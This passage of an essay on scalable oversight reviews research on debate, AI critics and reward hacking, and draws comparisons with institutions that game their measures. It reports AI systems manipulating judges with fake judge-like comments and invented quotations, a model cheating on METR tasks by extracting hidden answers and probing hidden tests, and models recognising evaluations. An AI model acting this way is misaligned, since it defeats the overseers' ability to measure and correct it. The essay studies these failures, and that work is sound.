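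Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought a long period of slow decline was unlikely. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI systems to use them to build better ones and undo much of the damage. If people had lost the power to do this, he thought they would soon lose nearly all control. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had written that he expected people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing the most likely ways to fail.

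In response to Shulman's first possibility, a commenter called SoerenMind pointed out that an imperfectly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment. People would be safe if they could check its proposals, but then supervision would have been fairly easy anyway. Shah's and Shulman's optimism therefore depends partly on whether AI help lets people recognise good work they could not have judged alone.

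### What the remedy requires

For better oversight to cure outer misalignment, four conditions have to hold. Institutions have failed to meet each of them at least once.

| Condition | A finding from institutions |
|---|---|
| Overseers can judge what people care about | The effect of Texas school ratings on pupils' earnings became visible only when the pupils were 25 |
| Their judgements decide what developers train for or customers buy | Records of Indian nurses' absences lost their force when officials excused the absences |
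| Gaming does not move elsewhere | When Medicare Advantage began paying by diagnosis, insurers gained members who were cheap for their diagnosis |
| Those who deploy AI want the better measure | Polluting plants in Gujarat that chose and paid their auditors got far more flattering reports |

These cases show how each condition can fail, but they don't show that it must. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly after researchers changed who assigned and paid them. Still, meeting one condition cannot make up for failing another, as the nurses' accurate attendance records showed.

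### Oversight tools as better measurement

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than the truth. An *AI critic* only looks for faults in another system's work. Researchers often compare both with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. Automated checking removes the judge, for example by running a program against tests.

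| Improvement | Examples in AI oversight | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Averaging several verdicts from an AI judge | The judge makes the same mistake every time |
| Verification | AI critics, debate, automated tests | The critic misleads the judge, or the tests miss a fault |
| Breadth | Judging the reasoning as well as the answer, or following results after release | Nobody thinks to measure something important |

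Judging the reasoning behind a result can improve the result and reveal more about it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites research in which supervising the intermediate steps of mathematical work led to better results than supervising only the final answers.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends keeping measures of safety, fairness and reliability separate, because a combined score can rise while one of them gets worse. It also proposes that every major evaluation should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to measure.

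### Does AI help people and weaker systems judge better?

Researchers usually test oversight on questions with known answers, so they can tell when the judge is wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger AI system proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker system judged whether the answer was correct. They tried five pairings of stronger and weaker systems.

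In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy. The score is on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. With simpler instructions, the gain in one of these pairings fell to 7 points. One judge gained 14 points even though it could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles alone. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters in training because approving wrong answers would teach the system to produce more of them.

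The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings. There it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often once a critic had commented on it. Indonesian villagers may have reacted similarly when they knew that government auditors were coming. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that before relying on a critic, developers could test whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

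Almost all of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. If that holds more widely, a single critique could provide most of the benefit of a full debate with less effort.

People also seem to benefit from debate, though from a low starting point. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technical subjects. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of a strong AI system, and chose again. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject.

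| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard from one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The 16-point gain after a debate is substantial, but two in five people still chose the false statement, compared with half if they had guessed. Results for AI judges varied, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could have been chance, but in most settings debate gave weaker AI systems no gain comparable to people's.

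Debaters can also win over a judge without a better argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of AI debates about detective stories in which one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. Among 369 participants, these tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The true shift could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show which tricks worked.

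The researchers used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so those in an ordinary debate might be less effective. But training would also select for manipulations that work, so the study is more relevant to debate in training than to debate between untrained systems.

None of these experiments tested the kind of judgement Christiano was most concerned about. They used questions with checkable answers, such as who the culprit is in a detective story or whether a program passes its tests. It may take decades to discover whether an AI adviser has helped Bob choose the society he wants, and people may still disagree about it then.

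### When the judgement becomes the target

Developers can use an overseer's verdicts to train a system, and customers can use them to decide which answers to accept. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes these uses and notes that a user usually sees only one model's answer. The customer is then in much the same position as the people in Carro's consultancy experiment, who did not become more accurate. In earlier experiments with human consultants, judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

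In training, a system can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. A *reward model* is an AI system trained to predict how people would rate an answer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described how, as a system is trained against a reward model, the reward model's ratings can keep rising after a truer measure of quality has begun to fall. The open question was whether better oversight could prevent this.

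In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested AI critics under training pressure. They trained an AI system on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker system as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them for training only in a comparison run, so in the other runs the answers served as a measure that training did not target.

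With the judge alone, approvals kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers averaged eight separate verdicts from the judge on each solution, which made the scores more precise but did not remove the judge's consistent errors. The system learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to add comments that seemed to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments.

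In another run, the same system also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The fact that accuracy lasted is probably more useful, because on a task without known answers, developers could not see when accuracy had begun to fall and would not know when to stop training.

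But the critic gamed the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first system reply restored much of the lost accuracy, though its replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it.

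Two other attempts to improve the measure performed worse than the judge alone. One asked the judge to compare two solutions, and the other made the system set out its work in numbered steps with length limits. Both sound sensible, so a developer without the correct answers might have adopted either and seen approvals rise.

Other experiments have been less successful. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious complaints. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges of mathematics are easy to exploit through training when developers use them without worked examples. Together, these results support critics as a partial remedy in mathematics, but they do not show that a critic would help where nobody can look up the answer.

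### AI systems that exploit their tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's *50 percent time horizon* is how long skilled people need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating.

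| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR defines cheating here as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results and the general trend.

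Better verification can show that a score is false without showing what the true score would have been. Detecting the invalid attempts may have kept METR from publishing a figure over twenty times too high, but so many attempts were invalid that METR had too little evidence left about the longest tasks.

For example, METR reports that the model cheated on one task by using its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests, and on another by extracting hidden code that detailed the expected answer. An insurer may also study a payment formula for weaknesses, but it has to obey the law and usually needs months to change what it does.

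METR was cautiously reassured by these findings. The cheating was fairly obvious, and OpenAI's monitoring had also picked up incidents inside the company, so more dangerous behaviour might have been visible too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a fall in recorded crime could mean that there was less crime or that less of it was recorded.

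Developers can keep a check on gaming by leaving some evidence out of training. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering. Penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a system to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. If developers only read the chain of thought, it can still serve as a measure that the system hasn't been trained to satisfy.

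This evidence shows that AI systems exploit weak points in their tests, and that gaming can move from the system producing an answer to the one criticising it. It does not establish how much gaming a typical improvement in measurement shifts elsewhere. For example, Kenton and colleagues checked whether final answers were correct, but not whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound.

### When checking costs more than doing

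Even a reliable measure helps only if somebody pays to use it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, February 2026), a theoretical paper, compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having people verify the result. Cheaper computing and accumulated knowledge quickly reduce the cost of doing the task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. The paper uses the term *measurability gap* for the growing difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

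They think this explains why the first successful AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Longer and more important tasks take more time to check, but competition still pushes companies to automate them. The danger is greatest where work is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify.

A hypothetical engineering firm shows why leaving work unchecked can be profitable. An AI system writes each report for $1, and the client pays $100, which is what a sound report is worth. One report in ten contains a fault that causes $1,000 of damage, but the firm has to pay only $100 of that. An expert can check a report and correct any fault for $60.

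| | Firm's profit per report | Benefit to society per report |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | $89 | −$1 |
| Expert checks every report | $39 | $39 |

The firm will check only if checking costs less than $10, its expected share of the damage. An oversight tool that cut the cost from $60 to $20 would make checking much more worthwhile for society, but the firm still would not check. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, it would check every report even at $60. Catalini and colleagues recommend such liability rules, along with public investment in verification.

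They also warn that fewer people may be able to check AI work in the future. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, and companies that automate it stop training their future experts. Current experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. This could lead to what the paper calls a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people get less and less of what they want.

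These predictions come from a model whose result depends heavily on verification staying expensive, and scalable oversight is an attempt to make it cheap. Catalini and colleagues object that AI systems checking other AI systems may share the same blind spots and create false confidence. The mathematics and coding experiments show that such checks can sometimes work, but not that they would keep up in every field. People also don't need to check every piece of work. The Gujarat audit reform rechecked only a fifth of the readings. But checking a sample would offer little protection where a single fault could cause a disaster.

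Developers have some reason to want better measurement, because a system that gets wrong mathematical answers past its judge will disappoint customers who need correct ones. They have less reason to pay to measure harm that affects other people or appears years later. Outside evaluators may not be free to make up for this. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

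### How AI systems differ from schools and insurers

An AI developer can start several training runs from the same system, change only the measure and compare the results, whereas a researcher cannot make a school repeat a year under a different target. Kenton and colleagues did this with several forms of debate and found the word-limit problem before anyone relied on the critic. The American job-training programme, by contrast, went almost a decade between its main revisions.

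Developers can also test a system on thousands of cases without paying or punishing anyone, and keep some of those tests out of training, though they have to guard them carefully. Issues in Science and Technology recounts how questions from several standard benchmarks got into the training data for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. After that, a good score on those benchmarks could reflect familiarity with the questions.

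Another advantage is that overseers can redesign an AI system's rewards. New York teachers altered exam scores partly to help their students, a motive that officials could not remove by changing the marking rules. In one of the mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues instructed the AI system to give wrong answers, but training it to win the judge's approval overrode the instruction. The same pressure also overrode good instructions. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them because attacking earned a higher reward.

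AI systems also find loopholes faster than institutions, and they can do so without anyone deciding to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that an AI system can adapt to its evaluation by itself, while the evaluation is under way. This applies more to training than to outside testing, where evaluators usually examine a finished model. But a finished model may still recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, so its behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour at work, even if the test is repeated many times.

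Shared errors among AI judges could cancel much of the benefit of cheap checking. Suppose an AI judge misses 100 out of 1,000 faulty answers. A second judge with the same error rate but unrelated weaknesses would miss about 10 of those 100, while any number of copies of the first judge could miss all 100. When Carro and colleagues grouped AI judges, none of the grouping methods significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. Judges from different developers may share fewer weaknesses, but their errors will still overlap if they were trained on much the same data.

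An AI judge may become easier to fool as the system it oversees becomes more capable, whereas China's automated air monitors do not become easier to fool as factories become more productive. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and others that tested oversight in four kinds of game, including debate. Debate worked best at a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Developers can also improve the judge, so the outcome depends on whether it improves as fast as the system it judges.
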